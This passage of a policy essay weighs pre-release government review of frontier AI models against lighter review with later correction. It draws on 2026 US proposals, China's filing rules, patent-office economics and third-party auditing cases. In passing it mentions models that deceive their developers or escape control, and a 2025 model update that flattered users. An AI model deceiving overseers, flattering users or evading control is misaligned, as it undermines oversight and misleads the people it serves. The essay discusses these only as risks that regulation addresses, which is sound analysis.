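Suppose a dangerous release would do $100 billion of harm, the reviewer catches half of dangerous models, and each review costs society $200 million. If blocking a model prevents all of its harm, review is worth its cost when more than one model in 250 is dangerous. If blocking prevents only a tenth of the harm because a rival is about to release an equally capable model, the threshold rises to one in 25.

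The weakest point in the case for examination may be *s*, although much of the public argument is about *p* and *H*. OpenAI developed a model with similar hacking ability soon after Mythos. A rule that binds every American developer would raise *s*, and so would using the delay to prepare. While Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, the organisations that had it could look for flaws in their own systems. But Lawfare's article cautions that small businesses and nonprofits lack the staff to use such advance warning. The delay also keeps a good flaw-finding tool from defenders outside the chosen group.

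American review would not stop a foreign developer from releasing an equivalent model either. Amodei would deal with China by tightening controls on chips, blocking remote access to data centres, better protecting model weights and cracking down on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). These measures might extend America's lead and so leave time for a review, but the case for examining American models then depends on how well a separate policy works.

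### What the 2026 proposals would have a reviewer decide

American legislators showed little interest in prior approval before 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Congress has since considered going further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

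*The FRONTIER Act*, a House bill, defines "critical safety incident" much as California does, covering stolen model weights, loss of control and models that deceive their developers. Third Way, a centre-left think tank that favours mandatory vetting, objects that the bill does not require a decision on release. Without that requirement, the government could learn a great deal about a dangerous model and still have no duty to act.

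OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) has the same gap by design. It would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the government's testing centre, then called CAISI, before public release. The centre would assess each model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would make that decision, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. Congress would set a time limit for the evaluation. If the centre missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

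Anthropic has published or circulated several versions of its position, and they differ on what would justify a block. Amodei's June essay compares AI models with aircraft and argues that the government should block or reverse the release of a model that fails independent safety tests. The framework published with it is more cautious and offers legislators a choice of powers. Under one option, the agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. The violations include a missing report, an independent evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and an evaluator not having enough time or access to do the job properly. The agency could seek to stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the violation. An unfinished review would therefore count against the developer, whereas OpenAI's proposal would have the opposite effect.

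By October Anthropic was showing Congress a confidential draft bill with a much higher bar. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

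"Imminent" is a hard standard to meet before release, when nobody has yet misused the model. An official would have to show that disaster was close, while a developer with little evidence of safety would not have to show anything. The burden of proof would fall on the official, as it does in a patent office, even though the product might kill people.

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), went further again. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model. If a model presented "an unacceptable risk to the public", the government could block its commercial release, its training or its use inside the company. Stanton's summary of the plan includes a well-defined administrative process for such decisions, but no deadline for the tests and no rule for what happens if they run late. Developers would presumably have to wait, unless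 Congress added a time limit like OpenAI's. The plan may not become law while Donald Trump is president. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto any AI regulation Congress passed.

### A gate that opens on schedule

Khan's paper is a line-by-line markup of OpenAI's blueprint and takes the same title. Her main criticism is of the time limit, which lets the developer go ahead if the evaluator runs late. She argues that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is already closer to an adviser than a gatekeeper, and that the time limit removes the remaining obstacle to release when the agency is busiest. The requirement therefore binds developers only to the extent that the agency can keep up with releases.

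Suppose the centre can finish 12 evaluations a year and developers submit 20 models. Under OpenAI's rule, eight models a year would be released before their testing was finished, and they might not be the safest eight. Some of these releases would be false approvals. If developers had to wait, the backlog would grow by eight models a year, and after three years a new model would join a queue two years long. Safe models held in that queue would be false refusals. More staff would reduce both kinds of error.

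Khan suggests making a time-limited extension the default. This would help when three companies submit models in the same month and the centre can catch up afterwards. It would help much less with a permanent shortage of evaluators, because the extension would run out too.

OpenAI's blueprint would start mandatory evaluation only once the centre had enough expertise and capacity, so the system should not begin with a backlog. It would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, which gives developers with government customers a reason to want the review finished. But capacity may later fall short, and the blueprint does not deal with delays that developers cause. A statute could start the review period only when the reviewer has working access to the model, and pause it while the developer answers questions.

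American drug law once had a rule much like OpenAI's. Under the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected or extended the period. In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, received the application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She doubted the safety data and kept returning the application as incomplete, and each resubmission started a new 60 days. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress ended automatic approval.

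Kelsey could hold the drug back because the law let her decide when an application was complete. An AI reviewer with a fixed deadline and no such power could have similar doubts about a model and be unable to stop its release.

The FDA still lets companies proceed by default at an earlier stage. A company that wants to begin testing a drug on people must file its plans, and it can start after 30 days unless the agency objects. The risk is tolerable because early trials involve few people, under medical supervision. Legislators could treat AI similarly. If the regulator missed its deadline, the developer could release the model to a small group of vetted users, but general release, and above all the publication of weights, would have to wait for a decision.

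### What drug approval has besides a reviewer

People who call for "an FDA for AI" are usually thinking of the FDA's veto. That veto works because of arrangements the agency and the industry built over decades.

The agency and the company can agree in advance on a drug trial's endpoints, the outcomes it will measure, such as survival after five years or a certain fall in blood pressure. Whether the drug reached the endpoint and whether the trial was sound are difficult questions, but a reviewer can answer them. OpenAI's blueprint repeatedly refers to "severe risk" but, as Khan points out, never defines it. Under a law that left the term undefined, a reviewer could run excellent tests and still have no basis for saying that a model had failed.

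Drug trials also proceed in stages. A company usually begins with a few dozen people, moves to a few hundred, and then to several hundred or several thousand, and it can stop at any point if the results are bad. AI developers have started to release some models in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But there is no rule about what a developer must learn from the early users before it can release the model to everyone else.

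The burden of proof falls on the applicant, who must supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works. The FDA can refuse a drug because the evidence is poor, without proving that the drug is harmful. Such a rule would suit a small AI regulator, which could ask for better tests instead of finding the danger itself. But legislators would have to accept a finite set of tests and the risk that a model that passed them might still be dangerous.

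Some differences between drugs and AI models would remain even with good rules. A drug company needs hospitals and patients to run a trial, so outsiders know about it. An AI company can train a powerful model and use it internally without anyone else noticing, which helps explain why Amodei's November plan covers internal use. A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas developers keep changing a model's safeguards and the tools it can use. OpenAI wants rules on when a new version needs another evaluation. If the rules are too strict, the reviewer will have more small updates than it can evaluate, and if they are too loose, the model in use will no longer be the one the reviewer approved.

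Speed is the other problem. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. In the same essay where he recommends aviation-style testing for AI, he complains that drug regulators will be too slow for the medicines AI helps to discover. An AI reviewer will have weeks or months, so it can adopt the FDA's burden of proof more easily than it can require the same depth of evidence.

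### China's filing system

China already requires approval before release for many AI services, although it officially calls the procedure a filing. Rules in force since August 2023 apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal use. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots.

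A national standards committee published the pass marks in February 2024, in a document that a similar national standard replaced in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, the provider checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The provider also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from inciting the overthrow of the socialist system to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. Assessors put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The 5% limit is unusual in AI regulation because it penalises a model for being too cautious.

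The provider can run all these tests itself or hire someone to do it, so up to this point officials are reading a developer's account of its own product. They then do some testing of their own. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were questioning companies' models, in some cases at the companies' offices, and that one firm had failed its first attempt without getting a clear reason. The process could take months. A provider cannot lawfully launch the service until it completes the process, so when the regulator is slow, the developer has to wait.

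The regulator had admitted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. Many of these are specialised products for a single trade or company, so the total is a poor guide to how many advanced models officials have examined closely. The regulator publishes the names of the services it admits but not test results or a list of refusals. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what share of applicants fail, or whether they usually fail because the model is dangerous or because it gave an answer that embarrassed the government.

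China has shown that a state can run prior approval for hundreds of services if it defines unacceptable answers and makes providers do most of the work. But its pass marks suit only harms that grow with the number of bad answers. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. That may be tolerable for insults, but it makes no sense for instructions on spreading a pathogen, where one accurate answer could be enough to cause the harm. The 2024 document mentions biological and chemical weapons only as longer-term risks that providers should watch.

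### The Fable 5 directive

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could take a frontier model off the market without an approval system. On 12 June Anthropic announced that it had disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, following an export-control directive. The directive required the company to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. A company that does not know its users' nationalities has little choice but to cut everyone off.

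Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days and was the most capable model Anthropic had released to the public. The government gave national security as its reason. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, recounts that Anthropic disputed the danger of the technique officials had flagged. Anthropic argued that rival models could do the same and that the government had shown it almost none of the evidence. The article takes no side on the danger, but complains that the country has no neutral way to settle such a dispute.

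The directive came after the release, so it was not a pre-deployment review. It was also hardly an examination in the patent office's sense. Someone in government had evidently looked at what the model could do and objected to something specific, but there was no published standard to judge it by. A patent examiner who rejects a claim must at least tell the applicant why. The main export-control statute, passed in 2018, also exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary rules on public notice and judicial review.

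A month earlier, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) had discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to make developers submit models for vetting. Export controls gave officials a way to stop a model without that authority. Officials may have used similar pressure more than once. In August, ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI is campaigning for a federal statute, so it has reason to stress the faults of the current system, but the secrecy of the August framework makes the claim hard to rebut.

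Supporters of examination can therefore argue that the United States already has a veto over releases, and that a statute would add a standard for using it, a requirement for evidence and a right of appeal. Anthropic had asked for much of this two days before its announcement. In its June framework, it proposed that the agency hold equally capable models to the same standards and that developers have a fast route to court.

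## The case for light review and later correction

A body that examines every product before release spends most of its effort on products that would have done no harm. Supporters of light review would pass most products after a quick check and save the expensive work for the few that turn out to matter. The best-known version of this argument is Mark Lemley's *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001). Lemley thought the American office was right not to examine applications much more closely, though he did not claim that it did its job well. Courts were striking down 46% of the patents whose validity they ruled on.

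Lemley favored light review because most patents never affect anyone. Owners let nearly two-thirds of them lapse early by not paying the renewal fees, which were then between $830 and $2,910. Companies acquire patents to impress investors, to have something to trade if a rival sues, or because staff get a bonus for each one. Lemley estimated that owners sue over, or collect royalties on, only about 5%. When a patent does matter, the company accused of infringing it has a strong incentive to challenge it, and its lawyers and experts may spend hundreds or even thousands of hours on the challenge. An examiner spends about 18 hours and has nothing at stake. Economists call it "rational ignorance" when people decline to buy information that costs more than it is worth.

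### The calculation of 2001

Lemley started from 275,000 applications and 150,000 new patents a year. A new application cost about $20,000, including legal and office fees, and a continuation (a follow-up to an earlier application) about $5,000. Applications cost $4.33 billion a year in total, and lawsuits another $2.1 billion. He put the cost of negotiating licences without a lawsuit at $524 million, though he admitted that nobody knew how many patents companies licensed.

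He then supposed that the office doubled examination time to 36 hours. Each application would cost 50% more, mainly because lawyers would have more rejections to answer, and both applications and grants would fall by a tenth. The total cost of obtaining patents would rise by $1.52 billion. With fewer patents to fight over, spending on lawsuits and licences would also fall by a tenth, saving $262 million, or just over a sixth of the added cost.

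Several of these inputs were guesses, so he tried others. If companies licensed 15% of patents, at a higher cost each, the saving rose to $476 million. If the extra hours removed every patent that a court would have struck down, the saving rose to $1.21 billion, still less than the extra hours would cost. He also estimated that closer examination could prevent at most $443 million in payments to owners of bad patents who charge just less than a lawsuit would cost.

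Lemley did not recommend abolishing examination. Nobody knew how many spurious applications would arrive if the patent office stopped examining them, and examiners do make applicants narrow claims that might otherwise cover a whole industry.

He did want courts to trust the office less. Challengers had to prove a patent invalid by "clear and convincing evidence", even when the examiner had never seen the document that showed the invention was old. If the early check is quick and the later one defers to it, nobody looks closely. The Hamilton Project's *Aligning Patent Presumptions with the Reality of Patent Review* adds that courts' willingness to enforce undeserved patents encourages strategic applicants to keep filing. Similarly, if a court treated a two-day government check of an AI model as evidence that the model was safe, the check would weaken the later correction meant to make up for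 its brevity.

### The recalculation of 2019

Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, replaced the main guesses with estimates drawn from 3.9 million applications. They compared examiners' decisions before and after promotions that cut their time per application, and used the difference to predict the effect of doubling that time for all examiners. Doubling it would require about 7.7 million more examiner hours a year, at a cost of $660 million.

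Against this, Frakes and Wasserman counted three savings. Lawsuits would fall by 44%, saving $491 million a year after discounting for the years before a typical suit. The office's appeal board would hear 272 fewer challenges, down from 378, saving $112 million. Applicants would argue with the examiner for about half a round less, saving $301 million in lawyers' fees. The savings total $904 million, and they concluded that the office's ignorance was irrational.

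| Effect of doubling examination time | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patents granted | 10% | 27% |
| Fall in litigation costs | 10% | 44% |
| Added cost | $1.52 billion, including applicants' lawyers | $660 million, office staff only |
| Savings | $262 million | $904 million |

The result reverses only if the estimates of both savings and cost change. Using the newer estimates of 27% and 44% in the 2001 calculation raises the savings to about $1.07 billion, which is still below the cost of $1.52 billion. If the cost falls to $660 million but the extra hours still remove only a tenth of patents and lawsuits, the savings remain at $262 million. More time is worth buying only if examiners use it to stop many more bad patents and applicants' legal bills do not rise much in response.

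The second condition is less certain. Without the $301 million saving in lawyers' fees, the measured benefits come to $603 million, less than the cost. A reviewer on the legal site Jotwell points this out and asks whether more time leads to fewer rounds of argument. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* reports that Frakes and Wasserman have doubts about their method here and "heavily discount" a first estimate of $602 million. The cost is uncertain too. Frakes and Wasserman assumed an examiner costs the office 2.04 times base salary. In their *Online Appendix to Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019), they also tried 1.5 and 2.5, which would put the cost at roughly $490 million or $810 million.

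Other critics doubt that examiners would find much in the extra hours. Gene Quinn, the patent attorney who founded IPWatchdog, calls it "simply erroneous" to assume that an examiner can find the best prior art at all, and says the office already struggles to hire and keep good people. Jotwell also asks whether thousands of new examiners would be as good as the current ones.

Both calculations leave out most of the harm that bad patents do to the public, such as raising prices and blocking later inventions. Counting those harms would strengthen the case for examination. Lemley's upper limit for avoidable payments to owners of bad patents shows how much those harms could matter. If the extra hours removed 27% of patents instead of 10%, that limit would rise to about $1.2 billion. Adding the savings on lawsuits and licences would bring the total above even his $1.52 billion cost estimate.

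Duffy (2019), in *Reasoned Decisionmaking vs. Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, objects to defending light review as "rational ignorance". Every sensible person stops gathering information when more of it isn't worth the effort, so an agency can't use the label to decide where to stop. The Patent Office would have to work that out, and Duffy finds no sign that it has. He also traces the phrase to the economics of voting. One vote hardly ever decides an election, so a voter has little reason to study the candidates, and governments create expert agencies to solve such problems. The same problem arises with AI, because a person who uses a chatbot to write letters has no reason to pay for a test of whether it would help a stranger attack a power station.

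### What later correction misses

Research on drug patents offers a rare measurement of how much harm the courts fail to undo. Frakes and Wasserman (*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, 2020) studied "secondary" patents, which cover features such as a drug's dosage or how patients take it and can keep cheaper copies off the market after the main patent expires. They estimated that giving examiners 50% more time on these applications would cost $20 million a year and save $32.2 million in litigation. The saving could plausibly be anywhere from $4.3 million to $46.5 million, so the reform might cost more than it saves in litigation.

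The larger effect was on patients. With fewer bad patents, the last patent on an average drug would expire 162 days sooner. Litigation would have achieved 68% of that reduction anyway, but many challengers settle, often agreeing to keep their own product off the market for longer. Only better examination would deliver the remaining reduction of roughly 52 days per drug. Across the about 119 drugs approved each year, Frakes and Wasserman valued the gain to consumers at $6.32 billion before discounting. This is not a net figure, because they did not subtract the value of new drugs that companies might never develop if they expected less protection. The courts were correcting most of the errors, but correcting the rest would still have been worth far more than the extra examination cost.

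### A rule for choosing between them

The case for examination weighed the cost of a review against the harm it prevents. The comparison with later correction counts only the harm that correction would not have prevented anyway. Let *c* be the cost of one review, including delay, *b* the share of reviews that catch a bad case, and *u* that remaining harm, plus whatever the correction itself costs. Examining everything pays when

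*c* < *b* × *u*.

Two invented examples show how much the value of a review depends on *u*. Suppose a company offers 2,000 architects a hosted AI tool that drafts planning applications. A review costs $500,000, and one review in 50 catches a bad version. A bad version would do $5 million of harm if it stayed in use, but the company can switch it off within a day of the first complaints, which prevents 90% of that harm. A review that catches a bad version therefore prevents only the remaining $500,000, so the average review prevents $10,000 of harm, a fiftieth of its cost.

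Now suppose a frontier model will reach tens of millions of people in its first week. A review costs $50 million, mostly through delay, and again catches a bad case one time in 50. A bad model would do $20 billion of harm. Withdrawing it would prevent only 40% of that, because so many people would have used the model before anyone understood the problem. A one-in-50 chance of preventing the remaining $12 billion is worth $240 million, nearly five times the cost of the review.

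If withdrawal could prevent 95% of the harm from the frontier model, $1 billion of harm would remain and the review would be worth only $20 million. In this example, review breaks even when withdrawal prevents 87.5% of the harm. So two people who agree on how dangerous a model is and how good the reviewers are can still disagree about prior review because they expect correction to work at different speeds.

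### Recalling and repairing a model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, restore an earlier version or add a filter. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. OpenAI said its tests before release had looked good, although some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Ordinary use revealed the fault faster than a longer review might have.

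That kind of correction depends on someone noticing and complaining. People could see that the model was flattering them. Someone who gets useful advice on making a pathogen has no reason to report it, and the eventual victims may never learn that a model was involved. Lemley's argument relies on a defendant with the money and motive to search for the patent's flaw, and for many of the worst AI harms, nobody is in that position until the harm is done.

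Incident reporting is meant to fill the gap, but it starts the correction only after someone in the company has recognised an incident. Officials then have to understand the report and decide what to do. California usually allows 15 days for the report alone, which is slow for a model that millions of people start using in its first week, though far quicker than patent law, where the average wait between the grant of a patent and a final court ruling on its validity was 8.6 years.

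A patch that filters out one way of asking for dangerous help may not block a reworded request, so the developer may need several attempts while the model stays on sale. Withdrawing the model is more reliable, but it also cuts off every harmless user, and a company or regulator may hesitate to withdraw a product that hospitals and banks have built into their systems. Withdrawal becomes more disruptive as more people come to depend on the model, which is a reason to decide early.

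A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once others have copied it. Meta gave researchers restricted access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week someone had put the weights on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating. A developer can publish a safer version, but the people most likely to misuse the old one have the least reason to switch, and they can often remove the safeguards with a little extra training. If someone stole a hosted model's weights, its developer would be in the same position. What remains is to protect the possible victims, for example by repairing the software that the model can attack. That helps, but it may take months and it leaves the model in use. For a dangerous open-weight release, *u* is therefore close to the whole harm.

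Liability makes developers careful before release, but it is weaker when victims cannot show what caused their loss. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare liability with approval before launch and forced withdrawal after bad news. In their model, liability usefully restrains activities that bring small benefits to other people. Where those benefits are large, it can deter companies from useful work, and the law should limit it. They also find that approval should be lenient wherever governments use it. AI is hard to place in this scheme because one model can bring large benefits to millions of people and catastrophe to others. Lenient approval is easier to defend for a hosted model, which the regulator can still order off the market, than for published weights.

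Sometimes a regulator can learn what it needs to know only by allowing a product's release. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, analyse activities, mainly company mergers, whose effects become clear only after they have begun, when undoing them is already expensive. They find that the case for later review is stronger if the company can credibly signal what it privately knows. An AI developer could do something similar through a staged release, if it published the results.

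### Close review for a few releases

The most defensible version of light review gives close attention to the few releases where mistakes would be large and hard to undo, and leaves the rest to later correction. Lemley himself saw merit in a system like Japan's, in which an inventor could file an application and put off its examination, but could not enforce a patent until the office had examined the application. Inventors then had to reveal which inventions they thought valuable, and examiners could spend longer on those.

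He and two other scholars later proposed a voluntary version, called "gold-plated" patents. As Meurer (2019) summarises it, ordinary patents would lose the presumption of validity, but applicants could pay for a more rigorous examination to keep it. The idea suits patents because a strong patent is worth paying for. An AI developer might pay for a similar certificate if customers or insurers demanded one, but a developer that suspected its model was dangerous would be the least likely to apply. The law would therefore have to choose which AI releases get close review.

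In *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents*, Tu and Lemley (2022) found that applicants often know early which patents will matter. Owners of drug patents that ended up in court had more often paid for fast-track examination, filed large groups of related applications and argued with the examiner instead of narrowing their claims. Examiners effectively had extra time for these related applications but often pasted in rejections they had already written. Tu and Lemley therefore propose that companies declare such applications at the start and that a team of three senior examiners review each one.

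Important AI releases should be easier to identify in advance than important patents. Nobody can say which of 150,000 new patents will be worth fighting over in eight years, and much of the case for rational ignorance rests on that. But a developer about to release a frontier model knows how much it spent on training, how many customers will have access on the first day and whether it plans to publish the weights, and the regulator can ask for these facts on one page. The argument for ignoring most patents therefore applies well to most AI products but poorly to the handful of releases that will reach millions of people at once.

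A workable rule might require close review before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model, offers a clearly more capable model to the public, or gives an existing model new powers, such as control of other companies' computers. Other releases would need only a short filing. A product could also need close review later, for instance when it passed a set number of users, because a modest tool can become important without a new release.

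Outsiders would still need a cheap way to challenge products that received only a light review. The American patent office's board has offered one for patents since September 2012, called inter partes review, which costs much less than a lawsuit. Meurer notes that most requests come from companies whose rivals are already suing them over the patent. An AI regulator could likewise let security researchers, customers and competitors submit evidence against a released model, and commit to replying by a deadline. Competitors would sometimes abuse this, so the regulator would need to be able to dismiss weak complaints quickly.

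The scheme depends on the accuracy of the one-page filing. A developer that understated its model's abilities would get the light review, and officials might learn the truth only from an accident. Tu and Lemley suggest that owners who fail to declare an important drug patent could lose the presumption that it is valid. The equivalent for AI would be to suspend the release until a full review was complete. That would be a serious penalty for the owner of a hosted model, but it would come too late if the model's weights were already public.

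## The case for accredited outside assessors

Even a regulator that examines only a few releases needs people who can test a frontier model, and most of them work for developers or for small organisations outside government. Supporters of delegation would have the outside organisations do the testing. These assessors can pay more and hire faster than the civil service, and they can apply what they learn from one developer's model to the next. Developers could pay for the tests. The public agency would accredit the assessors, check a sample of their work and withdraw accreditation from those that do it badly, which should take fewer staff than testing every model itself.

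Governments already delegate in this way. Private accountants audit listed companies, and private societies inspect ships on behalf of the countries where the owners register them. The usual weakness is that the inspected company chooses and pays its inspector. The main proposals for AI differ most on this point.

### Who chooses, pays and disciplines

| Assessor | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who can discipline it |
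|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded research centre | The Defense Department | The federal government | The department, through its contract |
| Licensed verification organisation | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | The licensing agency, by withdrawing the licence |
| Evaluator inside the laboratory | The developer, at present | Varies (METR took no fee) | The developer, by ending its access |

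The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that research centres check the NSA's decisions under Executive Order 14409, because the agency's director both sets the threshold for covered models and applies it. The Defense Department would appoint assessors from institutions such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. These institutions already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

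Using publicly funded research centres as assessors would make them independent of the developer but not of the government. The Defense Department sponsors the centres and includes the NSA, so a centre that contradicted the NSA would be contradicting part of its own sponsor. The proposal takes its procedure from FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for federal use, but improves on it by paying the assessor from public funds. Under FedRAMP, the cloud company normally hires and pays its own assessor. The outside assessment would also take time, and the order allows only 30 days of access.

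Licensed verification organisations would compete for developers' business on price and method. Gillian Hadfield, who also proposed the model registry, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have argued that government should set the outcomes it wants, license private bodies to achieve them, and require each developer to hire one. A California bill, SB 813, proposed a similar system when it was introduced in 2025. The state Attorney General would have designated the bodies for three years at a time, and a developer could have used their certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or damage caused by its model. That defence gives developers a reason to take part, but also a reason to look for the assessor most likely to approve their model.

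Evaluators inside the laboratory would see the most. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside teams "employee-like access", and in October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving it. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has a business partnership with Anthropic, so whether it meets this standard depends on how strictly Anthropic interprets it.

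Amodei compared these teams to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors work for the state, and the bank cannot remove them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some such employees.

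### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to organise assessors comes from pollution audits of factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a certified private auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator.

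The formal safeguards were strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports. But some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000.

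The trial covered all 473 plants subject to private audit around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

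Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the invented figures were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%, according to a summary of the trial by Duflo and colleagues. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report a false pass. The plants then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties.

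Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together and cannot say how much each contributed, but they argue that each change depends on the others to work. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor who hoped to be rehired would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

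A simple calculation shows how much rehiring matters. Suppose an assessor earns a share *m* of its income from one developer. A critical report loses it that client. A lenient report keeps the client, but if the regulator checks the report, the assessor loses its licence and all its income. If the regulator checks a fraction *q* of reports and always recognises leniency, honesty pays only when

*m* < *q*.

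If one report in five is checked, an assessor must earn less than a fifth of its income from any one developer. Few companies build frontier models, and an assessor with four equal clients would exceed that limit because each would provide a quarter of its income. If the regulator assigns the work instead of the developer, the assessor loses no income by writing a critical report.

Auditors and checkers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same methods, an advantage that an AI regulator lacks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because there are no agreed tests for loss of control. Two honest assessors could disagree about the same model because one was better at drawing out its capabilities. A regulator that treated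 every disagreement as cheating might punish the more skilful assessor.

### The PIP breast implants

European medical-device law shows what a public authority can overlook when it delegates. To sell a higher-risk device in the EU, a company needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private organisation designated by a member state. The manufacturer chooses the body and pays it. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company.

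From about 2001, PIP filled most of its silicone implants with a cheap industrial gel instead of the medical gel described in its approved file. TÜV Rheinland, which certified the file, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. In those years TÜV Rheinland never had the implants tested and never inspected the business records, which could have shown what the company was buying.

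The French regulator could see that the implants had a valid certificate, but it had not assessed them itself, and the body that had done so answered to the German authorities that designated it. As surgeons' reports of ruptured implants accumulated, the regulator sent its own inspectors to the factory in March 2010. They found the unapproved gel, and the regulator stopped sales that month. By then surgeons had put PIP implants into hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. A British review later estimated that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, though it found no evidence of a long-term toxic effect.

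A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013, and TÜV Rheinland has maintained that it was a victim too. When a German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body did not have to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records unless it had evidence that something was wrong. The EU has since tightened the rules, and notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples.

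An AI developer could do what PIP did, giving the assessor one version of a model and releasing another. Neither the assessor nor the regulator would notice unless one of them also tested the released version.

### METR's work at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times, with growing access. In May, METR (2026) assessed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". A competent outsider can find mistakes like that even without testing the model.

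The pre-release check of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied more on the developer. METR (2026) drew mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had ten working days of access to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

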